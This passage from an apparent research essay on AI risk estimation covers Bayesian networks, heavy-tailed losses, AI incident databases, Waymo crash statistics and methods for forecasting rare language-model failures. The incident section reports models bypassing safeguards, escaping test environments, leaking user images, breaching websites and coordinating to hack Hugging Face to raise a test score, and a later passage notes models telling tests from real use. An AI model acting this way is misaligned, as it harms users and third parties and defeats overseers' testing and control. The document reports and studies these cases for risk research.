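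A Bayesian network can represent such a condition. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. The hidden condition would have an arrow to each of the four steps. Observing an event changes the other probabilities in the network. If the agent makes a destructive change, the probability that the company is in the 50% state rises from one-third to 81%. The chance that all three safeguards then fail is 10%, compared with 0.9% if the steps were independent.

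*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by some of the same researchers as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, proposes such networks for monitoring how close a risk is to an agreed limit. But the networks need a lot of information. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

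Most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Murray and colleagues partly address this by making each step depend on the previous one and on the benchmark score. But they leave out some connections, such as the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack once it succeeds more often.

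Shared causes also matter when someone adds up the risks of many users. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, examine insurance for AI agents and consider a common failure, with probability q, that raises the expected claim from μ₀ to μ₁ for every customer at once. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

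instead of zero. If a common failure has a 1% chance and raises the expected claim from $1,000 to $1 million, the standard deviation stays near $99,000 per customer, however many customers the insurer has.

### Missing scenarios

An assessment covers only the paths that somebody thought to include. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and their companion report modelled nine scenarios. A Bayesian network normally includes a "leak" term for the chance that the harm occurs through a path outside the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the payment company's case, one overlooked path with a probability of 1 in 550 would roughly double the total.

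Participants at a workshop of 22 experts organised by Jackson and colleagues raised the concern that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe.

The choice of scenarios also weakens the original argument for building estimates from causes, which was that the worst events would be unfamiliar. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past, which they think is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months. They express the effect of AI as a multiple of the earlier risk, which is zero for an attack that has never happened, so the estimate for such an attack is also zero. They accept that entirely new threats need a different approach, and their models so far mostly estimate how AI changes familiar crimes.

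### The tail at the end of the chain

Even if every probability in the chain is right, the expected loss also depends on the severity distribution. Suppose the median loss at the payment company is $10 million and losses follow a Pareto distribution. The average loss is then $12 million if the tail index is 3 and $59 million if it is 1.1.

| How the four probabilities combine | Chance per year | Expected yearly loss, α = 3 | Expected yearly loss, α = 1.1 |
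|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the medians | 1 in 10,000 | $1,200 | $5,900 |
| Mean, independent steps | 1 in 550 | $22,000 | $107,000 |
| Mean, one shared cause | 1 in 48 | $250,000 | $1.2 million |

Every figure in the table uses the same median probabilities and median loss, yet the largest is about a thousand times the smallest.

The published AI models provide little evidence about the shape of the tail. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) holds the harm per successful attack fixed in its basic calculation, so AI can increase harm only by making attacks more numerous or more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues let the damage vary, but the curves they fit to the experts' ranges have a fixed maximum. Their simulation also varies the average damage per attack rather than the damage from individual attacks, so it gives a range for the expected yearly loss but not the chance that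 losses in a particular year will exceed some level. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates risks with heavy tails and recommend modelling the tail separately, which would again require estimating it from few large events.

Experts can also estimate a severity distribution directly. In the MIT survey described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts divided their probabilities over five years among levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. This method gives the worst outcomes an explicit probability, but it leaves out the chain of causes that would let someone check the estimate.

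No record of insurance claims for AI agents exists yet, so Xu and colleagues assumed dollar losses based on scenarios. They checked their categories of loss against 10,037 public cyber incidents and could assign all but one incident to at least one category. They then compared the size of their assumed losses with 31 publicly reported losses. These ranged from $812, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a customer, to a projected $2.3 billion from the 2024 cyberattack on the payment processor Change Healthcare.

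Xu and colleagues deliberately did not use either collection to estimate how often AI agents cause losses. That was sensible, because most of the incidents didn't involve an AI agent, and counting incidents doesn't give the number of losses per task that agents perform. The severity check is also weak, because the largest of the 31 losses is nearly three million times the smallest, and almost any assumed loss would look plausible within such a wide range. An expert who reviewed 300 of the study's labels accepted 295 unchanged, but Xu and colleagues note that this supports the labelling rules and doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

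### Checking one assumption at a time

Defenders of the method reply that its assumptions are at least visible. Two people who disagree about an overall probability may not know why, but if they each estimate the steps in the same chain, they can find where they differ. Murray and colleagues add that numbers can turn out wrong in a way that words like "significant" can't. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modelers have to revisit their estimates.

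To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they also secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one cyber scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The cybersecurity expert reviewing the scenario objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of past cases for comparison.

Researchers can check some steps by experiment, giving one group of novices access to an AI system, withholding it from another, and comparing how many in each group complete a task. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a risk model's estimates against such trials. They also recommend recording the evidence for every assumption and the confidence in it, and reviewing the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system.

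A rough model can still help people choose between safeguards. A safeguard that halves one of the four probabilities at the payment company halves every figure in the table, so people whose estimates of the expected loss differ by a factor of a thousand can agree on which safeguard reduces it most. They may disagree about whether the company should use the agent, since that depends on the size of the loss.

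Checking the individual steps doesn't validate the total estimate, because the catastrophes that would test it haven't happened. Reviewers also can't check a path that nobody wrote down. They can easily see the tail index in the model, but trials of the individual steps provide almost no evidence about it. For example, a trial might show that the company's tests miss one destructive change in ten, but the company still wouldn't know whether the resulting loss could reach $1 billion.

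## What AI incident records show about the size of harms

If harm from AI had a light tail, an average of past incidents would forecast the total well enough, and the four views would have little to disagree about. The public databases of AI incidents hold thousands of entries, but they can't show whether the tail is light, because few entries give the harm as a number and journalists' choices largely determine which events are included.

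### How an event enters the databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on people who submit news reports. Its editors merge reports about the same event into one numbered entry (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). By September 2026, AIID entry numbers had reached 1,697. One recent entry concerns an AI note-taker that added a false claim of drug use to a patient's medical record. Another concerns a man who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three children in Zürich.

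The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the same incidents. A language model reads the AIID's reports and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm in the category being rated. The scale leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses.

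The OECD runs a third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is mostly automated. It added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analysed 3,494 of its records, from January 2014 to October 2024.

Researchers in Beijing built *RiskNet*, a newer collection, by using language models to screen news articles in bulk (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It contains 54,386 incidents, about 32 times the AIID's highest entry number. Most of the gap comes from the difference in collection methods, so none of these totals is an estimate of how many AI incidents have happened.

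### Events with a known toll

A few recorded events have a death toll that anyone can check:

| Event | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 | 189 |
| Crash of a Tesla using Autopilot, May 2016 | 1 |
| Uber self-driving test car hits a pedestrian, March 2018 | 1 |
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | 0 |
| Knife attack in Zürich, October 2024 | 0 |

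The largest event, the Lion Air crash, accounts for 189 of the 191 deaths in the table, or 99%. The list is hand-picked, so this share is not an estimate for AI incidents in general, but it shows how much the total depends on whether one event is included. In that crash, software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down, which many engineers would call ordinary automation rather than AI. Without the Lion Air crash, the table has two deaths, one in each of two crashes, and no sign of a heavy tail. If the entry also covers the second 737 MAX crash, which killed 157 people the following March, its toll rises to 346.

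Financial losses have the same problem. In 2024, fraudsters used a deepfake video call to steal about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup, more than 30,000 times the $812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot's mistake. Xu and colleagues used the $2.3 billion cyberattack on Change Healthcare to check their loss estimates, though AI had no known part in it. Adding that attack would multiply the total by about 90.

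The size of the worst incidents probably depends more on the type of harm than on whether AI was involved. A single car crash can kill only a limited number of people, whereas a cyberattack can spread. Estimates for past cyber losses imply very heavy tails, which is some reason to expect the same of cyberattacks that use AI. This argument relies on the record of cyber losses, and the AI databases add little to it.

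### Why severity ratings can't give a tail index

Estimating a tail index requires knowing how many times larger one event is than another, but an ordinal scale gives only their order. An event rated 5 could be twice as bad as one rated 4, or a thousand times as bad.

Suppose 40 incidents are rated 4 or 5, and 10 of them are rated 5. If level 5 starts at r times the harm at which level 4 starts, a power law fitted to those two counts has an index of log(40/10)/log(r).

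| Where level 5 starts, compared with level 4 | Implied tail index |
|---|---|
| 2 times the harm | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.6 |
| 100 times | 0.3 |

The same ratings could therefore come from a distribution with a finite mean or an infinite one. Fixed boundaries in deaths or dollars would solve part of the problem, but the ratings still would not show how large the incidents above the highest boundary were. Thresholds in forecasting questions have the same limitation.

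Abraham and colleagues met this difficulty when they studied 75 incidents with automated vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 72 (96%) were rated negligible or minor, with 33 negligible and 39 minor. Three were rated substantial and none severe. The three substantial incidents were the navigation app Waze directing drivers towards wildfires, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise accident.

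The fatal Tesla and Uber crashes are not among the three, so they can't have been rated higher than minor. They rated this low because the ratings came from a field for impact on national security, the only severity measure the team used. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this field appears to capture regulatory or societal impact instead of physical harm, so the 96% is not evidence that accidents with automated vehicles are mild.

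To compare severity over time, the team gave the four levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. With those weights, the three substantial incidents account for 17% of the total. If a substantial incident were as bad as 1,000 negligible ones, the same three would account for 95%, and either figure is equally consistent with the ratings.

### A concentration index that is highest where harm is rarest

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) tried to avoid treating ratings as quantities. They used 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, exported in June 2026. Each incident had ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a 5.

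Economists use the Lorenz curve to show how unequally people share income, and the Gini index to summarise it in one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several dimensions. For each kind of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each of the five positive ratings, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then measured how unevenly the incidents were spread over the ratings. Environmental harm had the highest index, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure at 0.459, and malicious content had the lowest, at 0.359.

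The index measures how incidents bunch together on the rating scale, not how harm is divided among them, so a high value doesn't mean that a few disasters cause most of the environmental harm. If every incident had the same rating, the index would reach its maximum for this layout, 0.462. Environmental harm is almost exactly at that maximum because nearly every incident has the lowest positive rating, as one would expect when AI incidents rarely damage the environment.

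Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't indicate greater absolute severity, but they still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. That suggestion is hard to justify if a category can rank first because almost nothing happened in it.

### RiskNet's power law in news coverage

The number of news reports about each incident in RiskNet has a measurable tail. Zhang and colleagues grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 each. About 30% of incidents had one report, and the largest had 151. They fitted a power law to the upper end of the distribution and found an exponent of about 2.53.

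The paper doesn't specify which convention its exponent of 2.53 follows. If the exponent describes the density, as in Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's method, the tail index is 1.53 and the variance is infinite. If it is the slope of the paper's exceedance curve, the tail index is 2.53 and the variance is finite. The mean is finite in both cases.

Whichever it is, the number measures attention, not harm. One embarrassing answer from a famous company's chatbot can attract a hundred articles, while a fatal accident in a small town gets a paragraph in the local paper. A heavy tail in news coverage is therefore compatible with almost any tail in deaths or losses.

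Even as a measure of attention, the tail depends on how the software grouped reports. For each report, it retrieved the 150 most similar by full text and another 150 by details of the event. A report could join a group only if it matched every report already in it. The largest group has 151 members, equal to one report plus 150 matches, which suggests that the search limit may have cut off the tail.

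An earlier version of RiskNet let matches form chains, so that if A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This put more than 260,000 reports, about 98% of the total, into a single incident. Under the stricter rule that replaced it, the largest incident holds 0.06% of the reports. The stricter rule is clearly better, but it produced 476 groups in a test with 351 known incidents, so RiskNet probably counts some events more than once.

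### What the records leave out

Newspapers are more likely to cover a large event than a small one, which can make the tail of the harm distribution look heavier than it is. Suppose harm follows a Pareto distribution with index α, and the chance that an event of size x is covered rises in proportion to x^b. The recorded events then have an index of α − b, up to the size at which every event is covered. If α is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the recorded events will have an index of 1, so a harm with a finite mean would appear to have an infinite one.

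Missing large events have the opposite effect and make the tail look lighter. An event can be missing because a company settled a large claim in private or never discovered that an AI system caused a loss. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and users report too little. Correcting for both effects would require knowing how likely incidents of each size are to be reported, which nobody has measured.

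News-based records can rarely be compared with mandatory ones, but automated vehicles in California allow it. Companies that test these vehicles in the state must report every collision to it within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four automated-vehicle incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two monthly series. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

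After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, the AIID's figures rose with the news coverage, while Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell almost to zero. The two series would differ somewhat anyway, because the AIID also covers other places and events that aren't collisions. But someone using only the AIID would have concluded that the danger was growing when Cruise had just taken its cars off the road.

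Late entries also make the records harder to interpret. In September 2026, the AIID added an entry about a Kansas police officer who had been arrested almost four years earlier for misusing a licence-plate tracking system. For automated vehicles, reports came an average of 170 days after the event.

### One incident or tens of thousands

Database maintainers also have to decide what counts as one incident. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described 19 actions that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The AI Incident Database groups the institute's report with three others under a single entry. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in January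 2026. Maintainers could count a day's output at that rate, about 160,000 images, as one incident or count each image separately.

Companies hold many more cases than any public database. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. These included models bypassing safeguards, escaping from test environments and hijacking websites. Some incidents happened in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and some were failed attempts. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the laboratory.

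Some incidents had real victims. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Hundreds of agents also coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the most severe case so far. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and a spokesperson told Mills that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards.

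The number of incidents means little without the number of runs. AI companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a rate of a few per cent is enough to produce ten thousand incidents. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Those runs were deliberately adversarial, with tasks the model couldn't complete without escaping, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

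If the AIID added all of these cases, its total would grow more than tenfold, but the known harm would hardly change. Most would rank at the bottom of any severity scale or count only as near misses. Leaving them out is also a problem, because people then choose which cases to publish. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Such a list is useful for studying how models misbehave, but not for estimating how common each kind of incident is.

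Reporting laws haven't yet filled the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers, the breached companies and government evaluators. California officials said that even the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Company filings might be a better source for the largest losses. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 American companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's filings from the following 12 months and graded the strongest disclosure on a four-level scale, from a description of the incident to nothing related.

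The 307 matched incidents are 22% of the total, so even complete disclosure in filings by all 21 companies would leave out more than three-quarters of the record. Listed companies also have to disclose only what would matter to investors. For the largest technology firms, a loss of $100 million may not meet that standard, and harm to other people may never appear if it costs the company nothing.

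### Forecasting the number of incidents

The number of AI incidents is easier to forecast than the harm they cause. A team at an AI forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to predict 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. Its 90% interval for 2030 was about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, with a median of 1,902.

The multiples for 2030 use the actual 2024 total of 215 incidents as their baseline. Relative to the team's median of 302 for 2025, the interval implies growth of about four to eight times in five years.

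The team fitted the yearly totals with a Poisson regression, which assumes that incidents arrive independently at an average rate that changes over time. They let the trend's slope change in 2021 and gave recent years more weight. In a Poisson model the variance of the count equals its mean, so a year with an expected 1,902 incidents would fall within about 70 of that figure 90% of the time. The team therefore also used a negative binomial model, which lets the variance exceed the mean, as it does when incidents come in bursts. Uncertainty about growth accounts for nearly all of the final interval's width.

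To check the model, the team forecast each of three past years using only earlier data:

| Year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple formula based on the previous three years. But the simple formula was closer in 2022 and 2023, and the model's average error was lower only because of 2024. The team also widened the model's intervals until they contained all three results, so this coverage is not independent evidence of calibration. Three one-year forecasts are also weak evidence of how accurate a five-year forecast will be. Part of the growth the model predicts is built in by a rule that prevents implausible falls.

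The early signs are nevertheless good for the forecast. The AIID had 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and the MIT export of the following June had 1,498, which works out at about 450 a year. The team's median for 2026 was 438. (Some of the new entries describe older events, so the match is only approximate.)

Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure total harm. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, which can increase the count without any increase in harm. Wider use can also increase the count, even as each use becomes safer. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents involving automated vehicles in California stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, although the fall was not statistically significant.

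The harm per incident can change as well. The largest forecast growth is in deliberate misuse, from 76 incidents in 2025 to 691 in 2030. If most of those are small scams, six times as many incidents could mean much less than six times the harm. If severity has a tail index of 0.7 and no upper limit, six times as many incidents would raise the typical yearly total about 13-fold, because the worst incident is also likely to be larger when there are more incidents.

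## Whether small failures predict large ones

An AI model that has gone through a million trials without a serious failure could still have a failure rate of about three in a million, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So n trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n.

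A forecaster can lower this bound only with more trials or some other evidence. Smaller failures are the obvious source of such evidence, since they are far more common.

### Driverless cars and the 3/n rule

Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives one of RAND's figures, an instance of the 3/n rule: the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

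Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, has almost reached that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates that American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would produce about three deaths on average, and none about 5% of the time. The rule requires 272 million miles at the 2025 rate, or 303 million if the rate stays at the 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects for the first quarter of 2026.

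These figures assume no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even a clean record over that distance would show only that the cars are no deadlier than average. If they were in fact 20% safer, it would take about six billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating it. (The national rate is also a crude comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's own analysis covers city streets.)

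Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Chance alone could shift a count of 183 by about 15% either way, much less than the gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found nearly the same reduction, 81%, over about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

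Pooling the miles treats every version of the software as equally safe. Waymo regularly replaces its software, but points out that splitting the miles by version would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. Counting deaths separately for each version would provide almost no evidence about its safety.

### The accident pyramid

Deaths at work are too rare to measure well, so people have tried to infer their rate from the more common injuries. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, made the best-known attempt in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), where he estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew these numbers as a pyramid, and many concluded that cutting the small accidents at the base would cut the deaths at the top in proportion. The same idea is behind much of the enthusiasm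 for collecting near misses.

In insurers' terms, the claim is that the distribution of severity stays fixed while frequency changes. This is plausible for accidents with a single cause. Someone who falls off a ladder may get a bruise or a broken neck, and the difference is largely luck, so halving the number of falls should roughly halve the deaths from them.

Critics reply that the worst accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its American refineries were controlling the risk of such disasters. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower will overfill.

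Waymo's data allow a test of the fixed ratio. Among the human drivers, about 58 of the 1,024 injury crashes killed or seriously injured someone, or one in 18. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 183 injury crashes should have included about ten serious ones. There were about three, and the chance of so few at that ratio would be under 1%.

Waymo's mix of crashes differed from the human drivers'. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 for the human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Rear-end crashes, which are probably milder on average, therefore made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human drivers'. The figure of three may be slightly low, because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report. But the human injury total includes an upward adjustment for unreported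 crashes, and removing it would make the two ratios differ even more.

The pyramid's ratio overestimated Waymo's serious crashes. It could as easily have underestimated them, because a fault in a software update could affect every car in the fleet at once, and the crash records of human drivers contain nothing like that.

### Forecasting from near-failures in language models

Researchers can often calculate how close a language model came to giving a bad answer even when it gave a good one, which is a finer measurement than whether a car crashed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such calculations to build a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

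A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For most queries p is tiny, and most of the danger comes from the few queries where it is largest. Their method forecasts the largest p in a set of queries much bigger than the one tested.

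It has three steps. The researchers first estimate p for every query in a test set and convert it to a score,

score = −log(−log p).

The score rises from minus infinity to infinity as the probability p goes from 0 to 1, so a straight line can never lead to an impossible probability. The method fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one, then extends the line to rarer queries. The straight line follows from assuming that the highest scores belong to the Gumbel type of extreme value theory.

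In an invented example, one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.0001. A line through these two points gives the rest of the table.

| Share of queries at or above this level | −log p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

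Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two-thirds. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no bad answers, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce one about 1.7% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 produces a bad answer is higher, roughly 10%, because many slightly less risky queries add to it.

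The forecast is sensitive to its starting points. If the second value were 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast in the last row would be 0.003, and if it were 0.0003, the forecast would be 0.06. A tenfold difference in the input produces a more than twentyfold difference in the forecast.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of information that a model should refuse to give. They tried the method on two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a lognormal to −log p for all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten.

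| | Line through the top ten | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line was clearly better, particularly at avoiding false reassurance, and came within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average, so a developer who relied on one forecast could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

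The average error fell from mostly around two powers of ten with 100 test queries to between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000. The method was more accurate at forecasting how often p would pass a fixed level such as 50%, with an average error of 0.8 compared with 3.7 for the lognormal.

Most of these tests tracked the probability of one exact answer, which software can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. Real failures can be worded in many ways, so researchers have to sample answers and count the bad ones. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers per query, and 500 where bad answers were rarest. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but bad answers were fairly likely on these queries. By the 3/n rule, 100 good answers are consistent with a p of up to 3%, so sampling on this scale can't detect the tiny values that the method is meant to exploit. *Estimating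 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes queries whose harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples, and proposes a way to estimate such probabilities with less computation.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but that expectation is itself an extrapolation.

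### Newer models and rival methods

The method did worse in a later test on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models.

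They trace the errors to three sources. Random variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. A tail that isn't straight can make it too high or too low. The third source is the most worrying for predicting large failures from small ones. The test set may lack the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures, and extrapolating from ordinary prompts can't account for it. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

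Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until its failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut it by a factor of about three. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, since a model may learn to fail in ways the score misses.

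Other researchers make failures more common during testing instead of extrapolating to them. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set out this approach for language models, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Their method, importance sampling, draws risky inputs more often than they would occur in use and gives each failure less weight. If a type of input is 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that a model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word), which is much narrower than a type of behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

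*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. The method keeps the worst fraction of a set of prompts, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 30% of the final set reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0003. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. They studied mild behaviours that waste computing power, such as extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in actual use.

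OpenAI has the advantage of being able to base its forecasts on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), its researchers took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour with the rate after release. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for responses in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

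For GPT-5.4, a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates did about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the eleven categories where rates had changed by at least half. But it forecasts common failures by counting them, so its results don't show whether common failures predict rare ones. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so, as Williams and colleagues note, the simulation would probably miss it.

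### When use differs from the tests

All of these forecasts depend on the test inputs resembling real ones. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source and left other cases to future work. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts from only the mildest type of password attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

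The forecast also treats each query as an independent random draw, but users who find a query that produces a bad answer will repeat it and share it. In the invented example, the worst of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of producing a bad answer. If users send that query 100 times, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 81%. The risk then depends far more on how quickly people find and share the worst query than on the total number of queries.

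Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts applies here too, because even an accurate forecast would cover only whether a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it does. Eshra and colleagues measure degrees of severity, but only from features of the response itself, such as its length. Most harm happens later and depends on who acts on the response and what safeguards they meet.

### Perrier's model of sudden jumps

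Small failures would not help predict large ones if large ones began only beyond some critical point. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this possibility with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when conditions change slightly. Let c be a property that varies at random, such as the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while c is below a critical value c*. If c exceeds c*, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a new state, causing a loss that depends on how far it moves.

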